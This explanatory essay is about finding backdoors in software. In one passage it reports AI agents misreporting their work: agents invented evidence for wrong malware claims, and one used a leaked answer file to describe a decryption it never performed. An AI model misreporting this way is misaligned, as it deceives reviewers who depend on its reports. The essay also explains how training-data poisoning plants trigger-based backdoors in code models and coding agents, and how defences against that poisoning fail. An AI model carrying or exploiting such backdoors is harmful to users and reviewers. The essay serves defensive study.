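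Agents have an easier job with source code, where names and structure are intact. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* reports that the coding agent Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.3, succeeded on 84.5% of CyberGym tasks, which involve reproducing real vulnerabilities in projects' source code. That is much higher than any score on BinaryAudit, where the older GLM-5 found 19% of the backdoors.

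However, the two benchmarks measure different things. An agent reproducing a known vulnerability can assume there is something to find, while a reviewer looking for backdoors usually can't. Nobody has tried to make an accidental vulnerability look legitimate, either. CyberGym shows that agents can work through large projects and produce inputs that reach a flaw, but not how often they would notice an unfamiliar command in a file server or accuse an honest developer.

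Machine learning can also be applied to a project's history. Kokkonis and colleagues mention a recent method that analyses Git metadata, the information the version-control system stores about each change, but they say it still raises many false alarms. It might also miss a malicious change sent from a trusted developer's account, as in the PHP attack, because the metadata could look normal.

Lily found 90% of backdoored commits with far fewer false alarms than the agents in BinaryAudit, but its task was easier because it could compare two versions of a program, while the agents usually had one compiled program and no source. Lily can't detect a backdoor whose trigger the fuzzer never produces. An agent doesn't need the trigger because it can read the guard directly, but it can misjudge what a branch is for. Lily's alarms are based on an actual input that makes the program behave unusually.

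A project could use both methods. An agent could judge the few lines in each of Lily's reports without searching the whole program. An agent that found a suspicious guard could also pass the likely trigger to Lily as a seed. Neither arrangement would help with a backdoor that both methods miss.

### Reports that sound right

A reviewer who relies on an agent needs to know whether it actually did the work it reports. The security company Quarkslab ran into this problem in 2026, when it gave agents compiled programs and asked them to recover hidden text. Most sessions used Opus 4.6, and the later ones used Opus 5.

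Some of the programs contained self-protection code, which checks whether the program is running under a debugger or in an emulator. Agents repeatedly described this harmless code as spyware or remotely controlled malware. One reported a "reconnaissance and network beaconing backdoor". Once an agent adopted such an explanation, it kept it for the rest of the analysis and sometimes invented evidence to support it.

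The suspicion had some basis, since the backdoor in XZ Utils also checked for debugging settings before it did anything. But correct and incorrect reports were worded with equal confidence, so a reader could not tell them apart by tone.

A correct answer didn't prove that the agent had done the analysis either. In one session, the researchers accidentally left a file with the answers in the agent's workspace. The agent used the file and wrote a fluent account of a decryption it had never carried out. Quarkslab was testing text recovery, not backdoor detection, so these cases don't give a false-positive rate, but they suggest that reviewers should ask for evidence they can check, such as the exact lines, the path from the input to the payload, and a trigger that works on a fresh copy of the program.

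### When the analyser has a backdoor

The errors so far were accidental, but an attacker can also plant one in the model. Suppose an app store uses a neural network to label programs "safe" or "malicious". An attacker who can add to the network's training data inserts malicious programs that are labelled "safe" and all contain a certain code fragment. The network learns to associate the fragment with that label, and may then label any later program containing it "safe".

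The fragment could be as harmless as the impossible branch from the post office software:

```
if grams < 100 and grams > 1000:
    print("no number is both")
```

The network only reads this code, so unlike a payload it never has to run.

| | Backdoor in a program | Backdoor in an analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden functionality | The payload in the program's code | A learned response in the network's parameters |
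| Trigger | An input or circumstance during a run | A pattern in the code under review |
| What has to run | The guard and the payload | Nothing in the program |
| Result | Access or privileges | A wrong verdict |

An attacker could combine the two, using the fragment to protect a program that contains a real payload. Testing the program would reveal nothing about the fragment, since it has no effect on any run.

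Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, define such a backdoor by two operations. The trigger operation *t* changes a program *x* slightly, for example by adding the fragment. The target operation *r* changes the correct answer *y* into the one the attacker wants. If *F* is the trained model, the attack's success rate is the probability that

*F*(*t*(*x*)) = *r*(*y*)

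for programs and answers drawn from a stated distribution. If the attacker always wants the verdict "safe", *r* gives the same result for every *y*.

The malware verdict is only an example in their paper. Their experiments used models that predict a function's name from its code, trained on more than 400,000 functions each in Java and Python. One model read the code as a sequence of words and symbols, and the other read it as a tree of its grammatical structure. The trigger was either one fixed piece of dead code or a piece assembled at random from a set of patterns.

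With 1% of the training data poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen name in 94% to 99.9% of cases. The models' accuracy on ordinary code hardly changed, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The varied fragments worked almost as well as the fixed one, so searching the training data for one repeated snippet is not a sufficient defence.

It was harder to make the model alter a correct answer by adding "new" before the right name. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, this worked in 59% to 70% of cases for Java and about 18% for Python. An attacker who only wants the model to output "safe" has an easier task.

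### Cleaning the training data

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also adapted a defence from image recognition. It uses the model's own internal calculations to find the poisoned examples.

1. Train the model on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each example *x*, record a list of numbers *R*(*x*) that the model calculates internally while reading it.
3. Subtract the average list *R̄*, and find the directions in which the remaining numbers vary most.
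4. Give each example a score for how far it lies along those directions.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train the model again.

If the columns of *V* are the main directions, the score is the length of the projection onto them:

*s*(*x*) = ‖(*R*(*x*) − *R̄*)*V*‖.

The defence works if the trigger leaves a strong trace that the poisoned examples share in the model's internal numbers. The original method used one direction in those numbers, but changes to code can leave a more complicated trace than a changed pixel in an image, so the researchers used ten. They removed 1.5 times as many examples as they assumed were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples among 100,000, the defence removes 7,500, of which at least 2,500 are harmless.

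The table shows how often the trigger still produced the attacker's fixed answer after cleaning.

| Model | Trigger | 1% of data poisoned | 5% of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model, Java | Fixed | 0% | 0% |
| Sequence model, Java | Varied | 97.6% | 0% |
| Sequence model, Python | Fixed | 0% | 0% |
| Sequence model, Python | Varied | 0% | 0% |
| Tree model, Java | Fixed | 88.6% | 2.2% |
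| Tree model, Java | Varied | 92.8% | 31.6% |

The defence mostly succeeded when 5% of the data was poisoned, but it failed in three of the six cases when only 1% was. An attacker who poisons less data therefore succeeds almost as often and is harder to detect.

The table is also somewhat favourable to the defence, because the researchers tried two kinds of internal numbers and it shows results for the kind that generally suited each model. With the other kind, the tree model's 2.2% would have been 97.8%. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't easily tell which kind to use, and also has to guess how many examples to remove.

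In the last row, when 5% of the data was poisoned, cleaning removed 96% of the poisoned examples. Those that remained made up only about 0.2% of the original data, but the trigger still worked almost a third of the time.

Later work confirmed that very few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers How Bad Is It*, presented in November 2025, reports that 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 successfully backdoored models that describe code in words. A common defence removed none of the 20. An earlier version of the paper, *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025), found that the trigger's type, length and word rarity also affect how vulnerable a model is.

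How well the attack is disguised also matters. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, a defence cut the success rate of older attacks to 10% and 12%, but a stealthier attack still succeeded in 77% and 93% of cases on the two tasks tested. The good results from 2020 therefore apply mainly to attackers who poison a lot of data with conspicuous fragments.

### Dead fragments and rare fragments

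Another defence is to remove dead code from a program before the analyser processes it. A compiler can do this if it can prove that no input reaches the code. For example, a tool can delete the impossible branch above without changing what the program does. If that branch was the trigger, deleting it removes the trigger from the network's input.

The defence doesn't work on a fragment that can run:

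```
if grams == 48611:
    print("one exact weight")
```

The program would print the message for a parcel weighing 48,611 grams, so deleting this branch would change what the program does. A correct dead-code removal tool deletes only code that no input can reach, so it has to keep the branch even if nobody ever posts such a parcel. An attacker can therefore keep the trigger in place by using a fragment that rarely runs instead of one that can never run.

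Some code fragments that can never run also survive. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi note that the widely used compiler Clang, even at its highest optimisation level, cannot establish that the sine of a number is never below −2. The Java verifier JBMC, a more thorough tool, also failed on this example. Triggers that consist of a renamed variable are not dead code, but compiling the program without symbols would remove most of them.

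A defender could go further and delete everything that the tests didn't run. The analyser reads a copy, so the deletion would not break the program that customers use. But it would remove rarely executed triggers and payloads from the copy. The analyser might then correctly report that the copy was safe, while the original still contained the backdoor.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Removing poisoned training data can't prevent backdoors that poisoning didn't cause. In *PELICAN* (2023), Zhang, Tao and colleagues found such backdoors in normally trained models that analyse machine code. Defects in the data or the training process had caused them. A small fixed pattern, such as a single instruction, could make a model give a wrong answer, for example by classifying malware as safe. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data and only has to find a pattern that works.

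*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports that such natural backdoors are widespread in models that read source code. The study covered 44 combinations of models, languages and tasks, including defect detection, and found the problem in large models as well as small ones. The natural backdoors were less effective than planted ones. The largest models tested included GPT-3.5, which is years out of date, so the results don't show how vulnerable the best current models are.

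An agent with a backdoor can do more damage than a network that only outputs a label. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can plant backdoors in modern open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of the kind used in coding agents. A trigger anywhere in the agent's context makes the model issue a command the attacker chose, which the surrounding software runs on the user's machine.

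A reviewing agent takes the suspect program's code into its context, so the trigger could be in that code. The review itself could then cause harm, even if the program never runs. A reviewer can limit the damage by running the agent on an isolated machine without passwords or access to the project's repository. Isolation doesn't make the agent's verdict more reliable, so the reviewer still has to check it by other means.

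## What no analysis can guarantee

Some of the failures described so far are specific to particular tools. The agent that dismissed the dnsmasq backdoor could have traced where the command came from, and a better agent might do so. Other limits are mathematical, and better tools can't remove them. Most of these limits apply only to methods that must work for every program, or only when the attacker uses strong cryptography.

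### No checker is right about every program

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, however they are written. It shows that if some programs have a behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Printing a hidden message on some input is one such behaviour.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell whether a program ever prints the hidden message. To find out whether an unrelated program Q ever stops, they could ask the checker about this function:

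```
def test():
    run(Q)
    print("You found the hidden branch.")
```

If Q's own output is switched off, the message appears only if Q stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other behaviours, such as accepting a secret password.

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, used a more direct argument against a perfect virus detector. Cohen imagined a virus that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless. A version with a harmless message looks like this:

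```
def contrary():
    if not prints_message(contrary):
        print("You found the hidden branch.")
```

A function can run the checker `prints_message` on its own code, then print nothing if the checker returns "yes" and print the message if it returns "no". The checker is wrong in both cases. Keeping the checker separate doesn't rule out such a function, because the checker is itself a program and anyone who has it can copy it into another one.

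The contradiction disappears if the checker may answer "don't know". A cautious reviewer could also reject every program that contains a copy of the checker, which would rarely exclude a useful program.

Practical tools use this freedom. David, Bardin and Marion (2016), in *Targeting Infeasibility Questions on Obfuscated Codes*, describe two kinds of tool. The first answers "this code can run" or "don't know", and the second answers "this code can't run" or "don't know". Symbolic execution is of the first kind, since it proves that code can run by finding an input that reaches it. Their own tool is of the second kind. It starts at a suspicious branch and works backwards a fixed number of steps. If no program state that many steps earlier could lead to the branch, the branch can't run. If such a state exists, the tool answers "don't know", because something even earlier may rule that state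 out.

They used the tool on malware padded with junk code behind impossible conditions. One standard example is 7*y*² − 1 = *x*², for whole numbers *x* and *y*. It can never be true, because the left side always leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 4, and a square always leaves 0 or 1. Although finding all dead code is undecidable in general, the tool discarded almost half of the instructions in X-Tunnel, malware they describe as government-grade, as dead or spurious. To cope with disguised code, it relies on the routes seen in a recorded run, so it can occasionally declare live code dead.

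Other tools give an answer every time and accept that some answers will be wrong. In *Formal framework for reasoning about the precision of dynamic analysis*, Dalla Preda, Giacobazzi and Marastoni associate static analysis with false positives and dynamic analysis with false negatives, and work out when a set of runs misses nothing. The set must include at least one run of every kind that the property being analysed distinguishes. Their example is a program that runs one of three blocks, depending on whether a number is below 50, from 50 to 100, or above 100, so three runs are enough, one for each range.

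Three runs would also be enough to cover the three possible paths of the postage function, but one of them has to use a parcel of 48,611 grams. A tester therefore can't be certain that nothing was missed until they have found the trigger.

Another way around Rice's theorem is to restrict the programming language. If a language has no unlimited loops, every program stops and the proof above no longer works. The Linux kernel lets users load eBPF programs into it while it runs, but refuses any that its checker can't show will finish.

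Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a checker could examine every state a program can reach. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents, so the obstacle is time, even for programs without loops.

### Conditions that take too long to solve

A path condition can be short and still be hard to satisfy. This function takes three yes-or-no facts about a parcel:

```
def options(fragile, insured, express):
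    if ((fragile or insured) and (fragile or express)
            and (not fragile or express)
            and (not insured or not express)):
        print("You found the hidden branch.")
```

The program prints the message for only one of the eight combinations, a fragile, uninsured express parcel. With 100 such facts there would be about 10^30 combinations, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

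Solvers usually do far better than that by ruling out many combinations at once. Whether they could do so for every formula depends on an open problem. Finding values that make a formula of this kind true is called *satisfiability*, and any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly can be translated into a satisfiability problem. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size. A method that quickly solved every path condition would therefore prove that P = NP, meaning that every puzzle with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

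Even if they are right, only some formulas have to be hard. MineSweeper calculated triggers in two to 28 minutes, and a solver can handle a guard that compares a weight with 48,611 almost instantly. An attacker also needs a hard formula that they know a solution to.

Cryptography makes it possible to write conditions that are hard for anyone but their creator to satisfy. A *one-way function* is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographic hashes are designed to behave like one. If someone picks a long random password and stores its hash in a guard, everyone else has to guess the trigger. The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Both are unproved, although much of modern security relies on one-way functions existing.

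### When the trigger is also the key

A hash in the guard hides the trigger but not the payload. A reader who sees that a file server opens a command line after a successful hash comparison has reason to suspect a backdoor. An attacker can hide the payload too by encrypting it with a key derived from the trigger.

*Environmental Key Generation Towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) described programs that carry encrypted instructions and calculate the key from data in their surroundings. The program doesn't contain the key until it finds the right data, so taking it apart before then won't reveal the key. *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) reported that a compiler could automatically use a similar method to hide a substantial part of the trigger-dependent code in existing malware.

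This defeats forced execution, which could get past an ordinary hash check. The tool can still force the branch, but without the key it has no usable code to run. Static analysis can find the decryption routine and a block of data that looks random. *Representing and Reasoning about Dynamic Code* (Bartels, Stephens and Debray, 2019) points out that code a program creates while running is not available for static inspection. An analyst has to record it during a run, and will miss any code that run didn't produce.

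How well encryption hides a payload depends on how hard the trigger is to guess. Suppose a payload in the post office software is encrypted with a 256-bit key calculated from a parcel's weight. There are 2^256 possible keys, but weights from 1 to 50,000 grams produce only 50,000 of them. If each attempt takes a twentieth of a second, an analyst can try them all in 42 minutes. If the key were calculated from a long random password instead, there would be too many possibilities to try.

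Attackers who target a particular victim often have to base the decryption key on something guessable. Veracode's *Encrypted npm Packages Found Targeting Major Financial Institution* describes packages from November 2023 that could decrypt their payload only with information from the target's machine. The analysts worked out that the key was the internet domain name of a large financial institution. The decrypted program stole login details and sent them to a Microsoft Teams address inside the same company. Veracode therefore suspected an insider, a security exercise or an intruder already well established there.

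### An equation solver that decrypts code

SafeDep's *Why Does an npm Math Library Need an Encrypted Loader?* (2026) describes a more elaborate case. The npm package mathmain copied mathjs, a popular mathematics library, and added a hidden program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. The password was the data in a matrix (a table of numbers) that arises when someone solves a set of equations.

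SafeDep's analysts began examining the package on 17 September 2026. It looked like a renamed copy of mathjs with disguised code, but the equation solver contained a call that did not belong there. After calculating its answer, the solver passed part of its working to a function called `removeSolveValidation()` and stored the result, but never used it.

The call led to `isGraph()`, a function in a file of simple checks, such as whether a value is a number. Checks like these don't need to decrypt anything, but `isGraph()` turned the matrix data into text, used the text as a password to decrypt a file name, and then passed on the same password so that the file could be decrypted and run.

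The call was on an ordinary path. A test that solved equations could run it and still get the right answer, because the solver returned its result unchanged. Only successful decryption was rare, so a coverage report might not have shown the call as untested.

The first attempts to find the password failed. The analysts then cracked the encryption, identified the matrix that unlocks the payload, and published their account on 18 September. The payload received further encrypted code from an operator and ran it. It communicated through a public chat service and a blockchain network. The analysts found the same loader in two other packages. As with XZ Utils and indexed-btree, the loader was missing from the public source on GitHub.

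Encryption hid the payload's contents but made the package more suspicious. Even without the password, one could see that the package decrypted a file and ran it, which a mathematics library has no obvious reason to do. This would be weaker evidence in a commercial product, since some suppliers encrypt parts of their programs to prevent copying.

Another 2026 package, advertised for matrix calculations, used a similar mechanism, comparing the hash of its input with a stored value before decrypting anything. The database record that Hacktron relays classifies it as malware even though the payload is unreadable. The record lists cryptocurrency wallets as the inferred target, because the package also included wallet software. That may be right, but the wallet software could also have been included to communicate through a blockchain, as mathmain's payload did. An analyst who can't decrypt a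 payload may have good reason to reject the package and still not know what an infected machine has lost.

### A game between attacker and defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use a game to study when a defender can recognise a backdoor trigger. They were mainly interested in AI models that might behave well in training and differently afterwards, but their results are about functions in general. Each function takes a string of *n* bits and returns 0 or 1.

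1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function *f* from an agreed class of functions.
2. A referee draws the trigger *x*\* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* with a probability of at most ε on an input drawn from D.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*. The defender can read the function and draw more random inputs, and has to say which pair it is.

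A class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The defender has to judge a single input as it arrives, as a monitor on a running system would, but doesn't have to find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose this version of the problem because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) had used digital signatures to show that someone can give a machine-learning model a backdoor that no efficient method can detect from the model alone.

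The random trigger is essential. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 for exactly one input. If the attacker knew *x*\* before choosing *f*, they could choose the *f* that answers 1 on *x*\* and then move the 1 to another random input to get *f*\*. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would see a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with an input that almost certainly isn't that one, so they could do no better than guess.

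### Rarity can help the defender

A rarer trigger makes a backdoor harder to find by testing, but in this game it helps the defender. A smaller ε leaves the attacker fewer functions to choose from and makes the random inputs more trustworthy.

Suppose a function decides whether a parcel counts as heavy. The class contains all rules with a weight limit and at most one exception. The original returns "heavy" above 1,000 grams, and the backdoored version does the same except that it returns "light" at exactly 48,611 grams. If all whole-gram weights from 1 to 50,000 are equally likely, ε is 1/50,000.

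The defender draws about 10,000 random weights and records what the function returns for each. The chance that they include the trigger, 48,611, is only 18%. The defender then uses the recorded answers to predict the answer for the weight being examined. Since every other weight above 1,000 grams is heavy, the prediction for 48,611 is "heavy", but the function returns "light". Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote corrects for the samples that happen to include the trigger.

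The method becomes harder to apply as the class gets richer. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of answers. It is 3 in the parcel example, because a limit and one exception can produce all eight combinations for three weights but can't produce "heavy, light, heavy, light" for four weights in increasing order.

If *d* is the VC dimension, the theorem puts the best possible confidence at

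max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The bounds in the proof give the defender at most about a 15*d*ε chance of losing, if they repeat the sampling often enough. In the parcel example this is 15 × 3/50,000, or 0.09%.

The bound also applies to programs of realistic size. A one-megabyte program has eight million bits, so there are at most 2^8,000,000 such programs. Producing every combination of answers for *d* inputs takes 2^*d* different functions, so *d* can't be more than eight million. With a random 64-bit trigger and ordinary inputs spread evenly over all 64-bit values, the chance of losing is still less than one in 100 billion.

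So a defender with unlimited computing power could recognise such a trigger almost every time, but the general prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient method can learn the functions in the class from random examples. They also show that such learning isn't always necessary, by constructing a class of random functions that a defender can protect efficiently although no efficient method can learn it. However, their proof assumes that programs can access an enormous table of random bits.

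### Deep leaves and ordinary gates

Their result on decision trees is the most relevant to rare paths. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer, called a *leaf*. If all inputs are equally likely, the probability of reaching a leaf that takes *k* checks is 1/2^*k*, so the length of a path determines how rare it is.

The defender counts the questions and raises an alarm if there are too many. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and the limit is 30 questions, an ordinary input has less than a one in two million chance of exceeding it.

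A backdoor with a very rare trigger can't stay below the limit. Suppose the original tree reaches its answer for the trigger after at most 30 questions, and the backdoored tree after *k*. Together they read at most 30 + *k* bits of the trigger, and they also disagree on every other input that matches it on those bits. That is at least one input in 2^(30 + *k*). If the trees may differ on at most one input in 2^64, *k* must be at least 34, which sets off the alarm. The defence takes no longer than running the tree once.

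This is a proof that looking for rarely executed paths can work, but it depends on the structure of a tree. In ordinary programs, branches meet again and loops repeat, so the length of a path doesn't show its probability. Inputs are also rarely uniformly distributed.

A hidden function may not even need a rare path. Christiano and colleagues give an example found by Thomas Read, which looks like this with four inputs:

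```
original = d and c
altered  = ((a or d and b) and b or d and c) and c
```

The two differ only if `a`, `b` and `c` are true and `d` is false. With 65 variables, a formula built in the same way differs from its original on one input in 2^65. But if each logical operation is a separate gate in a circuit, every gate receives each combination of true and false on at least an eighth of inputs. A hundred random tests would have about a 99.9% chance of running every gate on every combination, and would almost certainly miss the trigger.

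The alteration still leaves traces. Multiplying out the brackets gives `a and b and c or d and c`, and in the 65-input version the first part is almost never true. Unused Circuit Identification should also flag it, since the final result equals `d and c` in every test that doesn't activate the trigger. But a reviewer who reads only the code that tests haven't executed could miss a hidden function that changes a result, as in this example. A payload that does something extra, such as opening a command line, still needs an instruction that rarely runs.

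### Backdoors that no efficient defender can recognise

The negative theorem is about *circuits*, networks of logical operations that can represent any calculation on inputs of a fixed length. It assumes that one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. The latter is a way of rewriting circuits so that no efficient method can tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that do the same thing. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender of general circuits of reasonable size can do noticeably better than a coin toss.

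In the proof, the original circuit uses a secret key to give each input an answer that looks random. The attacker makes a *punctured* copy of the key, which works for every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the answer to the trigger. The backdoored circuit uses this copy and, for the trigger, stores the opposite of the original circuit's answer. The attacker obfuscates both circuits.

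The defender can't distinguish the original circuit from the backdoored one, and comparing both with a third circuit explains why. The third circuit uses the punctured key but stores the correct answer. It behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the stored answer, and without the full key both possible answers look equally random.

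The theorem rules out a defence that works for all circuits, but it doesn't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in a given file server. The original circuit in the proof is already obfuscated and gives random-looking answers, whereas a file server must follow a published standard, and obfuscated code in an open-source project would be as conspicuous as mathmain's loader. Christiano and colleagues also note that a defender with the full key could easily detect the trigger. Knowing how a program was made can therefore make an otherwise impossible task easy, which is a reason to demand the source code and build history as well as the finished program.

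The positive theorems don't transfer directly to ordinary software either. They assume that the trigger comes from the same distribution as normal inputs, but the attackers who backdoored PHP chose the word "zerodium", and ordinary web requests hardly ever begin a header with it. A monitor trained on ordinary requests might flag the word as unusual, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

### What a proof covers

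*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. A proof covers rare paths as well as common ones. For example, the price in the postage function is always 4 or 9, whether the parcel weighs 500 grams or 48,611, because line 2 sends every parcel to one of two branches, each branch sets one of these prices, and nothing changes the price afterwards.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such proofs, because it only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. A proof about one program can use any insight into how that program works, and programmers can write the program to make the proof easier. If the proof is written in a suitable formal language, a computer can check it step by step.

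The main obstacle to formal proof has been the amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Even a finished proof covers only the claim it proves. For example, a proof might show that a library's test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input of up to 1,000 bytes. No amount of fuzzing could establish that, but the proof doesn't cover longer inputs, or functions in the library that the test programs never call.

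A larger gap is the choice of property. This login function contains a backdoor:

```
def login(user, password):
    if password == "teapot":
        return True
    return matches(user, password)
```

If `matches` is free of memory errors, so is `login`, because comparing the password with "teapot" reads only the memory it should and returns a valid answer. A proof of memory safety would therefore succeed and be correct, but it would not rule out the backdoor, which handles memory properly while carrying out an instruction that nobody should have written.

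Such a proof excludes backdoors that depend on a memory error, including the deliberate buffer overflows that Thomas and Francillon class as deniable. But it would not by itself have excluded the real backdoors in their table, which all used explicit branches.

To exclude the "teapot" backdoor, someone has to specify that `login` returns `True` only if the password matches the one stored for that user. The proof then fails on the second and third lines, which shows where the trigger is. But this specification doesn't cover a hidden network command that gives access without calling `login`. A complete guarantee would require specifying every legitimate way to gain access and proving that the program allows no others.

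The person who planted the backdoor could also write that statement. They could list the "teapot" login as an intended maintenance feature, and the proof would succeed. But the feature would then appear in a document that is meant for reviewers to read and is much shorter than the program.
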